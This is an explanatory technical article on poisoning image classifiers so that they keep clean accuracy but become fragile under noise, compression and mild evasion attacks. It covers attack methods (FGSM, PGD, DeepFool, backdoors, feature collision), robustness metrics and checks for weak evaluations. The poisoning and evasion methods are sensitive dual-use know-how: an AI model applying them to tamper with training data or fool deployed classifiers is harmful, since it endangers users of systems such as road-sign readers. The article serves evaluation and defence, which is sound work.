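# How poisoned classifiers behave under natural noise and mild evasion attacks

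## Poisoned data, small disturbances and what validation misses

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers feed labelled pictures to a model, usually a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers fit the labels, so nobody writes the recognition rules by hand. Anyone who can alter the training data can therefore influence the model. Data poisoning means tampering with that data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

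Such tampering can give a model hidden fragility, which means that its accuracy is near normal on undisturbed pictures but drops more than a reference model's when the pictures are slightly noisy, compressed or attacked. The reference model has the same design and is trained in the same way, but on untampered data. Hidden fragility can't be identified without this comparison.

Suppose a carmaker has an outside firm train a classifier to read road signs. The classifier correctly names nearly all the signs in thousands of clear test photographs, so the carmaker installs it. It then mistakes a speed limit for a stop sign on a foggy morning, or after an engineer compresses the camera images a little more to save bandwidth. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a model reads "Speed Limit 50" correctly throughout testing but fails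 in use, either under attack or merely in fog, rain or changing light. The paper's experiments used standard collections of small images and computer-generated random noise. They included neither road signs in fog nor re-compressed test images.

### What a validation score covers

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. The algorithm fits the model's parameters to the training data. Developers use the validation data, which the algorithm does not fit, to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They hold back the test data until the end for a final estimate of performance. Papers often use one held-out set for both validation and testing. A model's clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test inputs it classifies correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards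 institute NIST, separates the training stage from the deployment stage, in which the model labels new data, and places validation and testing before deployment.

The procedure assumes that the training data represent well enough the inputs the model will receive later, an assumption that the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) states explicitly. Poisoning breaks this assumption by changing the training data, while fog and compression weaken it by changing the later inputs.

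Even when no data has been poisoned, clean accuracy depends only on how a classifier f labels the test points. For N test pictures x₁, …, x_N with correct labels y₁, …, y_N, it is the fraction for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the test set is some thousands of isolated points in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Two classifiers can agree at every one of those points and disagree right next to them. Clean accuracy therefore doesn't measure the margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the model classifies differently.

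Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained an untampered linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the digits, but 99% after they changed every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in directions chosen to mislead it. That is a large change, but people can still read these nearly black-and-white digits afterwards. They also trained a larger network to resist such changes. During training, its error on clean validation images nearly levelled off while its error on attacked ones did not, so they used the attacked images to decide when to stop. Both results concern only deliberately chosen perturbations.

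### Disturbances, budgets and attacks

Natural corruptions are disturbances that aren't designed to fool the model, such as sensor noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression artefacts. An evasion attack deliberately changes an input at test time to fool the model. The two can look equally harmless to a person but differ greatly in their effect on the model.

Researchers limit an evasion attack by a perturbation budget, written ε, which is usually the largest change allowed to any one pixel. An ordinary digital photograph stores the brightness of each pixel in each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change each number by one, which no viewer would notice. A change of 3/255, a little over 1% of the range, is still very hard to see. At 8/255, about 3% of the range, a faint grain may show in smooth areas such as sky. In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?*,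 Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) adopted 8/255 from common practice in evasion research, as a bound that keeps altered pictures looking clean. They compared this with an earlier poisoning method that had a budget of 25.5/255, a tenth of the range, and made a picture of an aeroplane obviously noisy.

Papers on poisoning often use two budgets that are easy to confuse. One limits how much the attacker can change the training images, and the other limits how much an evasion attack can change an image at test time. In one comparison by He and colleagues, the training images carried changes of 3/255 to 8/255, while the evasion attacks on the finished models were mild, with a budget of only 1/255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a given attack, and the figure means little unless the attack and its budget are stated. Fog and compression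 have no such budget. Fog can shift a pixel's value by dozens of steps out of 255, far more than 8/255, but the shift isn't chosen to mislead the model.

Three attacks recur in the literature. All of them use the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's loss (the number that training reduces).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss L. The attacked picture is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where x is the original picture and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. FGSM takes a single step, so it needs little compute but is fairly crude.

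Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the picture back inside the budget after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. They found that the runs ended at very similar losses and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

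DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to a picture that flips its label. It treats the model as linear around the current picture, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. The size of the total change estimates the margin, but can overestimate it because the procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

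Adversarial training uses such attacks as a defence. The developer perturbs each training picture to raise the loss, then fits the model to the perturbed picture with its correct label. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a two-level problem of choosing the parameters θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, the method cut a network's error on FGSM-attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It takes extra computing time and, as Vassilev and colleagues note, usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

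### Four aims of poisoning

Classifications of poisoning usually list three aims: lowering accuracy in general, causing a chosen input to be misclassified, and planting a backdoor. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) and *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) both list these, in slightly different words. A fourth aim, lowering robustness while maintaining clean accuracy, fits none of those classes well.

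An attacker who wants to lower clean accuracy tries to make the model useless to everybody. Vassilev and colleagues describe early examples from spam filtering, where researchers wrote training "spam" full of words from legitimate mail so that the filter began to reject real messages. Flipping labels is a simpler method. Ordinary validation usually reveals this kind of poisoning because it lowers the accuracy that developers monitor, but only if the validation images are clean. A developer who splits one tampered dataset into training and validation parts may miss the drop, since both parts contain the same alterations. It is also unclear how easily the attack works on modern networks. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* rates existing methods that need access only to the training data as weak, and reports that they often fail on deep models.

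Other attackers want the model to misclassify one particular input and otherwise work normally. In one well-known method, feature collision, the attacker slightly alters some training pictures of one class until the network's internal representation of them nearly matches that of the target picture. The model then learns to put the target in the wrong class. Validation can hardly detect this, because the target is probably not in the validation set, and even if it were, one error among thousands of correct answers would barely change the measured accuracy. Feature collision is less reliable than the first reports suggested. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added the flips and crops that most developers apply to training pictures, its success rate fell to 51%, and that of a related method fell to 19%.

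A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of the picture. The attacker adds the trigger to some training pictures and teaches the model to associate it with a chosen class. The attacker must later add the trigger to the input too, so the attack requires access to both the training data and the input. Clean validation pictures do not contain the trigger, and a model with a successful backdoor still scores well on them.

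The fourth kind of attacker tries to reduce the model's tolerance of disturbance on inputs in general, without a trigger or a particular target. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, formally defined one version, the stability attack. Here f_P is the model trained on data with alterations P. An attacker on clean accuracy picks P to maximise the average of L(f_P(x), y), the loss on undisturbed inputs, whereas a stability attacker picks P to maximise the average of max L(f_P(x + δ), y), the loss after the worst perturbation δ within the budget. The stability objective covers chosen perturbations, not random noise, and has no term to protect clean accuracy. Deferred poisoning, the method of He and colleagues, does include such a term.

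Whether validation reveals the fourth kind depends on how well the protection works. On TinyImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, one of He and colleagues' networks reached 72% clean accuracy with or without the poison, so no ordinary check would have distinguished the two versions. On CIFAR-10, another network fell from 89% to 75% when poisoned. A developer who knew that this design normally reaches 89% would have looked for the cause, but one without a reference model might have accepted 75% as the best the data allowed.

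Vassilev and colleagues do not give this fourth aim its own class. They advise using standard performance metrics to detect poisoning, which is sound for attacks on clean accuracy but does not help when a poisoned model's clean accuracy is intact.

### What the evidence has to settle

A steep fall in accuracy under attack doesn't prove tampering, as the linear digit classifier's 99% error shows. Tao and colleagues argue that a stability attacker has already succeeded against ordinarily trained models, because such models are highly vulnerable to chosen perturbations even when the data are clean. They therefore directed their attack at adversarially trained models, which have some robustness to lose. Any other claim of hidden fragility has to show that the poisoned model loses more accuracy than a reference model, with each loss measured from that model's own clean accuracy. A poisoned model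 that starts 14 points lower will also tend to end lower, but that part of the gap is already visible in its clean accuracy.

A model can be highly vulnerable to PGD and still lose almost no accuracy to sensor noise. A simple calculation, which extends an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, shows why. Take a linear model with n inputs whose weights all have the same size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the model's score by εmn. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, the changes mostly cancel, so their average effect is zero and their typical effect is about εm√n. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, the attacker's change has about 55 times the effect of the random one, though both change each input by the same amount and look alike to the eye. The cancellation is exact only for a linear score. Where the slope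 of the loss changes quickly from one point to the next, random changes need not cancel, and deferred poisoning is an attempt to create that condition through the training data.

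## How robustness to noise and small attacks is measured

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define a classifier's corruption robustness as its average accuracy over the corruptions, such as noise, that it is likely to meet. They contrast this with its accuracy under the worst small perturbation an attacker could choose. A tester can estimate the average from random samples but has to search for the worst perturbation, and a poor search makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

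### Accuracy under natural corruption

The most direct test adds noise to the test pictures and counts the correct answers that remain. Let η be a noise vector whose n entries are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. The accuracy at that noise level is

A(σ) = share of test pictures for which f(x + η) = y,

and A(0) is the clean accuracy. From here on brightness runs from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is about 0.004, and σ = 0.05 corresponds to about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. One noise level is rarely enough. Very weak noise leaves almost any model unharmed and very strong noise reduces any model to guessing, so two models of quite different robustness can score alike at both ends.

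Small details of how noisy images are prepared can also change the measured accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network was 57% accurate when they added strong Gaussian noise to the images in memory, and 10% accurate on the published benchmark's images, which have the same type and level of noise but are stored as JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two sets. A poisoned model and its reference model therefore have to be tested on identical files.

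Comparing a poisoned model's accuracy under noise with a reference model's is misleading when their clean accuracies differ, because the gap under noise includes the gap on clean data. In one test by He and colleagues, Gaussian noise reduced the reference model's accuracy from 89% to 80% and the poisoned model's from 75% to 45%. The gap under noise was 35 points, but the accuracy lost, A(0) − A(σ), was 9 points for the reference model and 30 for the poisoned one, so the poisoned model lost 21 points more.

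The drop in accuracy does not always show which model is more robust. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 60% and another from 60% to 36%. The first loses more points (30 against 24), but the second loses a larger share of its correct answers (40% against 33%). With ten classes, guessing gives about 10%, so a model that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose. It seems safest to report all four accuracies. A tester can also compare the models only on pictures that both classify correctly when undisturbed, but this leaves out the harder pictures.

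Accuracy also shows only the net effect of noise, since noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore propose a flip probability, which for noise is the share of noisy copies that receive a different label from the original picture. Measuring it doesn't require correct labels, so an operator could use unlabelled pictures from a deployed camera. On its own, it can make a poor model look good, because a model that labels every picture "stop sign" has a flip probability of zero.

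To cover many kinds of disturbance in one score, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet validation pictures, each at five severities. The types range from Gaussian noise and motion blur to fog and JPEG compression. Fog usually hides more of an object than a change of brightness does, so they divided each model's error rate E by that of a baseline, an early deep network called AlexNet. For corruption type c and severity s, the corruption error of a model f is

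CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c}(f) / Σₛ E_{s,c}(baseline).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this over the 15 types, and a lower value is better. The relative form first subtracts each model's error on clean pictures:

relative CE_c = Σₛ [E_{s,c}(f) − E_clean(f)] / Σₛ [E_{s,c}(baseline) − E_clean(baseline)].

Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose corruption raises the baseline's error from 40% to 80%, model A's from 30% to 60%, and model B's from 10% to 55%. Model B has the lower corruption error, 69% against 75%. But its relative corruption error is higher, 113% against 75%, because its error rises by 45 percentage points and model A's by 30.

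Hidden fragility concerns how much a model deteriorates, so the relative form is the appropriate one. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline can replace AlexNet, and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives the formula with an unspecified baseline. A tester can therefore put the reference model in the denominator. A value above 100% then means that the poisoned model lost more accuracy than the reference model. For the pair of models above, a single-strength version of the formula gives 333% under Gaussian noise and 156% under Poisson noise, which imitates poor light. The poisoned model lost nearly the same amount under each, 30 and 28 points, but the reference model lost 9 points under Gaussian noise and 18 under Poisson noise. The ratio becomes large and unstable when the reference model loses little accuracy, so the losses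 should be reported with it.

An average over corruption types can also hide a weakness to one of them. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved the overall score on CIFAR-10 images but reduced accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 86% to 55%.

### Robust accuracy and the smallest successful perturbation

For chosen perturbations, the ideal measure at budget ε is

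R(ε) = share of test pictures for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ that changes no value by more than ε.

Researchers can't try every δ, so they report robust accuracy under a particular attack, as in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). This accuracy is an upper bound on R(ε), since a better attack may succeed where this one failed. Certified radii come from proofs, but *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that attacks are still useful for catching mistakes in the implementation.

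A large attack budget can hide a difference between models. A reference model and a poisoned model might both fall to zero accuracy at 8/255 but keep 60% and 15% at 1/255. This is why mild evasion attacks are used to look for hidden fragility. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends plotting attack success against the budget and increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every picture.

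A different approach lets the perturbation grow until the label changes and records its size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced such a measure along with DeepFool, and He and colleagues use it as their main measure of robustness:

ρ̂(f) = average over test pictures of ‖r̂(x)‖ₚ / ‖x‖ₚ,

where r̂(x) is the smallest successful perturbation that the attack found. The subscript p states how to measure size. With p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length, and with p = ∞ it is the largest single entry. A ρ̂ of 1% means that a change one hundredth the size of the picture was enough on average, and a smaller ρ̂ means a more fragile model. He and colleagues use p = 2 with DeepFool and p = ∞ with FGSM and PGD, so their DeepFool values are not on the same scale as the other two.

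Because ρ̂ is an average, it can hide a vulnerable group of pictures. If a model tolerates a change of 2% on half the pictures and almost none on the other half, its ρ̂ is about 1%, the same as for a model that tolerates 1% on every picture. But a very small attack would succeed on about half the pictures against the first model and on none against the second.

A larger problem is that r̂(x) depends on the attack. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained a ρ̂ of 0.19% with DeepFool and 4.7% with FGSM, about 25 times as much. Part of the difference arises because they ran FGSM with one budget for all pictures, the smallest that fooled 90% of them.

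Such an overestimate doesn't always cancel when two models are compared. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM-attacked pictures and tracked its robustness with both DeepFool and FGSM. DeepFool showed a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data. FGSM did not show this loss and later exaggerated the effect of the training. The 2024 preprint of the deferred poisoning paper reports a similar disagreement. When He and colleagues poisoned only 20% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, the DeepFool-based ρ̂ fell from 1.19% to 1.03% and the PGD-based one barely moved (0.94% to 0.97%), but the FGSM-based one rose from 1.86% to 2.53%, which on its own would suggest that the poison had made the model more robust.

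### From margin to random noise

Everything in the last few paragraphs concerns chosen perturbations. To see what a smaller margin means for random noise, suppose that the boundary near a picture x is flat and lies at a distance r. Let w be the vector of length 1 that points straight at it. Only movement along w brings the picture closer to the boundary. Noise η moves it in that direction by

wᵀη = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

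This is a sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = σ². The picture crosses the boundary when wᵀη exceeds r, and therefore

error under noise = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The number of dimensions n has dropped out. It does affect the length of the noise vector: the average of ‖η‖² is nσ², and when n is large almost every noise vector has a length close to σ√n. Nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary and does no harm.

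For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and σ = 0.05, the noise vector is about 0.05 × 55.4 = 2.8 long. With a margin of 0.10, the error is Φ(−2) = 2.3%. If poisoning halves the margin to 0.05, the error under the same noise rises to Φ(−1) = 15.9%, nearly seven times as high.

An attacker needs a change far shorter than 2.8. A change of length 0.10, spread evenly over all the values, moves each one by less than half a brightness step. An evasion attack at 1/255 has a length of up to 0.22, so if w involves all the values about equally, the attack crosses the boundary at either margin. In this example, robust accuracy at 1/255 would be zero before and after the poisoning, and only the noise test would show a difference.

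A noise test can also miss a large loss of margin. Halving a margin from 0.30 to 0.15 raises the error at σ = 0.05 from almost zero to 0.13%, which is hard to detect with a few thousand images. Noise tests are sensitive to lost margin mainly when σ is about as large as the margin, which is another reason to use several noise levels.

Real boundaries are not exactly flat, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a related result for curved ones. If the boundary is flat enough, its distance from the picture in a random direction is about √n times the margin, up to a constant factor. Their condition for "flat enough" is strict, because a large ball must fit against the boundary at every point, on either side, without crossing it. For CIFAR-10 and a margin of 0.10, the ball's radius would have to exceed 1,500, while the whole space of possible pictures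 is 55 from corner to corner. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network may fail it and still follow the √n rule.

Fawzi and colleagues then checked four networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In their main measurements, they drew m random directions and searched for the smallest successful perturbation that combined them. In theory, its size should be √(n/m) times the margin. With m between n and n/100, the average result was within 10% of that value for every network. These perturbations were not purely random noise, since even with m = n/100, an attacker can combine about 30 directions on CIFAR-10. The theoretical guarantee is looser for a single random direction. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of several classes met.

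Ford and colleagues used a method closer to an ordinary noise test. For each test picture, they found the noise level σ at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the nearest error. They then compared the distance to the error PGD found with the distance predicted by the flat-boundary formula, r = −σΦ⁻¹(0.01). Most pictures lay near the predicted line, both for ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and for networks trained on noisy pictures, but individual pictures can be far from it. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the formula predicted a distance of 0.081, and PGD found an error at 0.159.

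Adversarial training weakens the relation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in the study was further from the line than the other models, and its errors were further away than expected from its noise results. An adversarially trained model for handwritten digits became more robust to small chosen perturbations but no more accurate in noise.

Part of the relation holds without assuming flatness, as Ford and colleagues show with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. An attacker who starts from one of these copies therefore has an error close by. But errors close to a picture do not guarantee errors under noise. If the misclassified region is a thin spike, an attacker can find it, but random noise will almost never land in it.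 Without a test on noisy pictures, a low ρ̂ is therefore only weak evidence that a model is sensitive to noise.

None of these networks was poisoned, so it would be risky to assume that the flat-boundary formula carries over to deferred poisoning.

### Input curvature

The margin describes where the label changes, and input curvature describes how the loss behaves around the picture. Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the n input values. The Hessian H is the n × n matrix that records how each entry of g changes as each input value changes: Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. For a small change δ,

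L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Now let δ be Gaussian noise η and take the average. The term gᵀη vanishes, because every entry of η averages zero. In ηᵀHη, the products of two different entries also average zero, and each squared entry averages σ². What remains is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is called the trace, tr(H). Hence

average rise in loss under noise ≈ (σ²/2) · tr(H).

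The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues of H, which are the curvatures along n perpendicular directions. Noise is spread over all of these directions, but an attacker can choose one and can also use the gradient. With a perturbation of length q, the attacker can raise the loss by at most about q‖g‖ + ½q²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

Noise and a small attack can raise the loss by very different amounts. If the gradient at a CIFAR-10 picture is zero and tr(H) = 100, noise with σ = 0.05 raises the loss by 0.125 on average, however the curvature is distributed. If all the curvature lies in one direction, an attack of length 0.10 raises the loss by 0.5, four times as much as the noise, with a small fraction of its length. If the curvature is spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, the same attack raises the loss by less than 0.0002. A poisoner can therefore help an attacker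 by making the loss curve sharply in a single direction, but has to increase the total curvature to make the model sensitive to noise.

He and colleagues work with tr(HᵀH), the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian H. A large value means the loss curves strongly in at least one direction. It doesn't show whether the curvature lies in one direction or thousands, or whether the loss bends upwards or downwards, so it does not determine the effect of noise. They report that computing the full Hessian takes about 8 seconds for CIFAR-10 images on a graphics card. Multiplying H by a single vector v, without writing H out, takes about 0.008 seconds. A tester can estimate the trace of H by averaging vᵀHv over many random vectors.

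Curvature describes the shape of the loss, which can change even when the labels don't. For example, multiplying a network's final scores by ten changes the loss and its curvature but leaves every label and every margin the same. The Hessian also describes the loss only in the immediate surroundings of a picture. Many image networks are made of units whose output follows straight lines joined at kinks. The Hessian at a point doesn't reflect kinks a short distance away, and a noise vector of length 2.8 may well cross many of them. Curvature can therefore help explain a drop in accuracy under noise or attack, but it can't replace measuring that drop.

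### Signs of a weak attack

A classifier may appear robust to chosen perturbations only because the attack was too weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists checks for this. A larger perturbation budget should make the attack succeed more often, and a very large one should reduce accuracy to chance. If doubling the number of steps changes the result, the attack had not finished. The paper also warns against relying on FGSM alone, because it was never intended as a strong test.

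Another check on the list is that an iterated attack such as PGD should do better than a single-step attack such as FGSM. Every picture that FGSM can produce also lies within PGD's budget, so PGD's best perturbation is at least as damaging. When FGSM does better, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) concludes that the iterated search is probably stuck at a local optimum. The steps may also simply be too few or too small, since k steps of size α change no pixel value by more than kα. If kα is less than ε, the attack never uses its whole budget.

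The comparison by He and colleagues shows this warning sign. At a budget of 1/255, their untampered CIFAR-10 VGG16 network kept 65% accuracy under FGSM and 71% under PGD, and PGD was also weaker in the rest of the comparison. But in their ρ̂ results for the same network, PGD succeeded with smaller perturbations than FGSM (0.94% against 1.86%). Poor PGD settings at 1/255 are therefore a more likely explanation than something in the network that defeats iterated attacks.

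A weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. In research on poisoning, it can exaggerate the damage if it fails to show how fragile the reference model is. Under FGSM, the poisoned VGG16 scored 14% and the reference model 65%, so a better attack could lower the poisoned model's score by at most 14 points but the reference model's by much more. The gap between the two under attack may therefore be smaller than it appears, although the results under random noise don't depend on the quality of an attack.

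PGD can do worse than a single-step attack for a harmless reason. If it keeps perturbing a picture after the model has misclassified it, it may push the picture back to the right answer. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) documents a dispute over a defence called Sabre, whose developers said that iterated attacks would beat single-step ones if they perturbed only correctly classified pictures. Counting an attack on a picture as successful if any attack fools the model at any step avoids this problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* likewise recommends taking the worst result for each picture, rather than the average result of the worst attack.

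*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a much higher success rate for multi-step attacks such as PGD than for single-step attacks such as FGSM as a sign that the gradient at the picture does not point in a useful direction. High curvature could also cause such a gap, because the slope at the starting point is then a poor guide to the slope a little further on. FGSM may therefore be a particularly bad test for a model whose curvature someone has deliberately raised.

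Researchers do not agree on one best attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. In a comparison on adversarially trained models, it always left lower robust accuracy than a standard form of PGD, at every fixed step size tested. However, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step size, and sometimes does worse. A practical approach is to run several attacks that work in different ways, including at least one that doesn't use gradients, and to publish their settings.

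Random noise is an easy way to check the results of an attack. If noise of the same size fools a model more often than the attack does, the attack is faulty. Ford and colleagues also ran noise tests on several published defences that had seemed to work only because they disabled gradient-based attacks. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have exposed the problem early.

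## How clean models behave on noisy and compressed inputs

Clean models, which are trained on untampered data, can have the same accuracy on clean images but lose very different amounts of accuracy on noisy and compressed ones. An investigator who compares a suspect model with a reference model therefore needs to know how much this loss varies among clean models. The measurements below concern natural corruption, except for one study of certified robustness, which concerns deliberately chosen perturbations.

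### ImageNet-C and its first results

The usual test is ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs for which Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the mean corruption error. Its 15 corruption types fall into four groups. The noise group has Gaussian noise, shot (Poisson) noise and impulse noise, which scatters stray coloured pixels. The blur group has blur from poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zooming. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and brightness changes. The digital group has contrast changes, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

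A program generates the corruptions and varies them where it can, so the fog differs from picture to picture. Severity 1 may be barely visible, while severity 5 can destroy much of the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because a model trained on them looks more robust than it is. They supply four extra types for tuning, including speckle noise and spattered mud, which is why some later papers count 19 types.

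The first results, from 2019, covered networks from AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers still use as a reference. Clean error fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50. On corrupted pictures, ResNet-50 made 80% as many errors as AlexNet under Gaussian noise, 78% under motion blur, 66% in fog and 77% under JPEG compression. But its relative mCE was 105%, which means it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did, so its advantage on corrupted pictures came from its higher clean accuracy.

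A clean model can easily look tampered with. SqueezeNet, an older, compact network, had nearly the same clean error as AlexNet (41.8%) and made about as many errors in fog, but it made 34% more errors on JPEG-compressed pictures. A tester who compared it with AlexNet and tried only compression would have found what looks like a hidden weakness.

### Where current models stand

Separate figures for each corruption are easiest to find for small models. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports them for DeiT-S on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another.

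| Accuracy of DeiT-S (%) | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 74.3 | 69.1 | 57.2 | 38.3 | 16.1 |
| Defocus blur | 63.5 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 |
| Motion blur | 70.3 | 62.9 | 53.2 | 43.2 | 37.3 |
| Fog | 68.0 | 62.4 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 38.3 |
| JPEG compression | 67.7 | 63.9 | 60.4 | 51.1 | 39.1 |

Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression have similar averages over the five severities, from 51% to 56%. But of the five disturbances in the table, Gaussian noise does the least harm at severity 1 and the most at severity 5. Two tests at different severities could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how vulnerable the model is to Gaussian noise compared with the other disturbances.

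Severity 5 may also be too harsh to represent ordinary use. *SwordBench* (2026) excluded it because it changes the images too drastically. The paper tested CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. Gaussian noise visibly reduced CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. These were the only two corruptions whose effect stayed consistent across versions of the network.

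On CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C, an ordinary model in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) averaged 86.9% accuracy over the 15 corruptions at severity 1 and 56.5% at severity 5. Specialised classifiers can fall further. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.57% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 67.8% under the strongest JPEG compression, 64.1% under the strongest blur and 23.9% under the strongest brightening. Additive noise was the second most damaging of the five disturbances tested. The developers think compression did comparatively little harm because their images were already JPEG files.

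The largest current models do much better, though their developers often publish only one combined score. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large networks by training a simple linear classifier on top of each. On ImageNet-C, where a lower score is better, the DINOv3 model scored 19.6 and the others scored between 22.7 and 40.0. Clean accuracy did not predict these scores well. SigLIP 2 was more accurate than DINOv3 on clean pictures (89.1% against 88.4%) but scored 30.0 on ImageNet-C. AM-RADIOv2.5 and EVA-CLIP differed by at most 0.1 points on clean pictures but by 5.9 on corrupted ones.

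Some of this progress may come from training on images that resemble the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a huge collection of web pictures of the kind used to train large models, and easily found examples resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. They argue that a model trained on such data has probably already been exposed to these corruptions. Their replacement test uses six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as building the picture out of tiles cut from other pictures. The best model, a large transformer called EVA, scored 67.5% on this test and a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%, although their clean accuracies were only 8.6 points apart. The best human participant scored 55.2%.

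A model trained on noisy and compressed web pictures is better prepared for users who send such pictures. In poisoning research, however, a noise test on that model may miss a weakness that a less familiar disturbance would expose. Other successors to ImageNet-C widen the range of disturbances. ImageNet-C-bar adds ten corruption types, and *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses shifts that grow gradually in strength.

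### Models that differ only in their random seed

A random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, typically fixes a network's initial parameters and the order of its training pictures. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Validation can't distinguish these models, so their behaviour on other inputs depends on arbitrary details such as the seed.

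To measure the effect, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a much larger network of the same family, from one checkpoint pretrained on a far larger image dataset. The BiT copies differed in the fine-tuning seed and in how that stage initialized parameters. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation across models, with every corruption at severity 5.

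| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Brightness | Motion blur | Contrast | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 19.7 ± 2.4 |
| BiT | 86.2 ± 0.1 | 72.3 ± 0.2 | 51.5 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |

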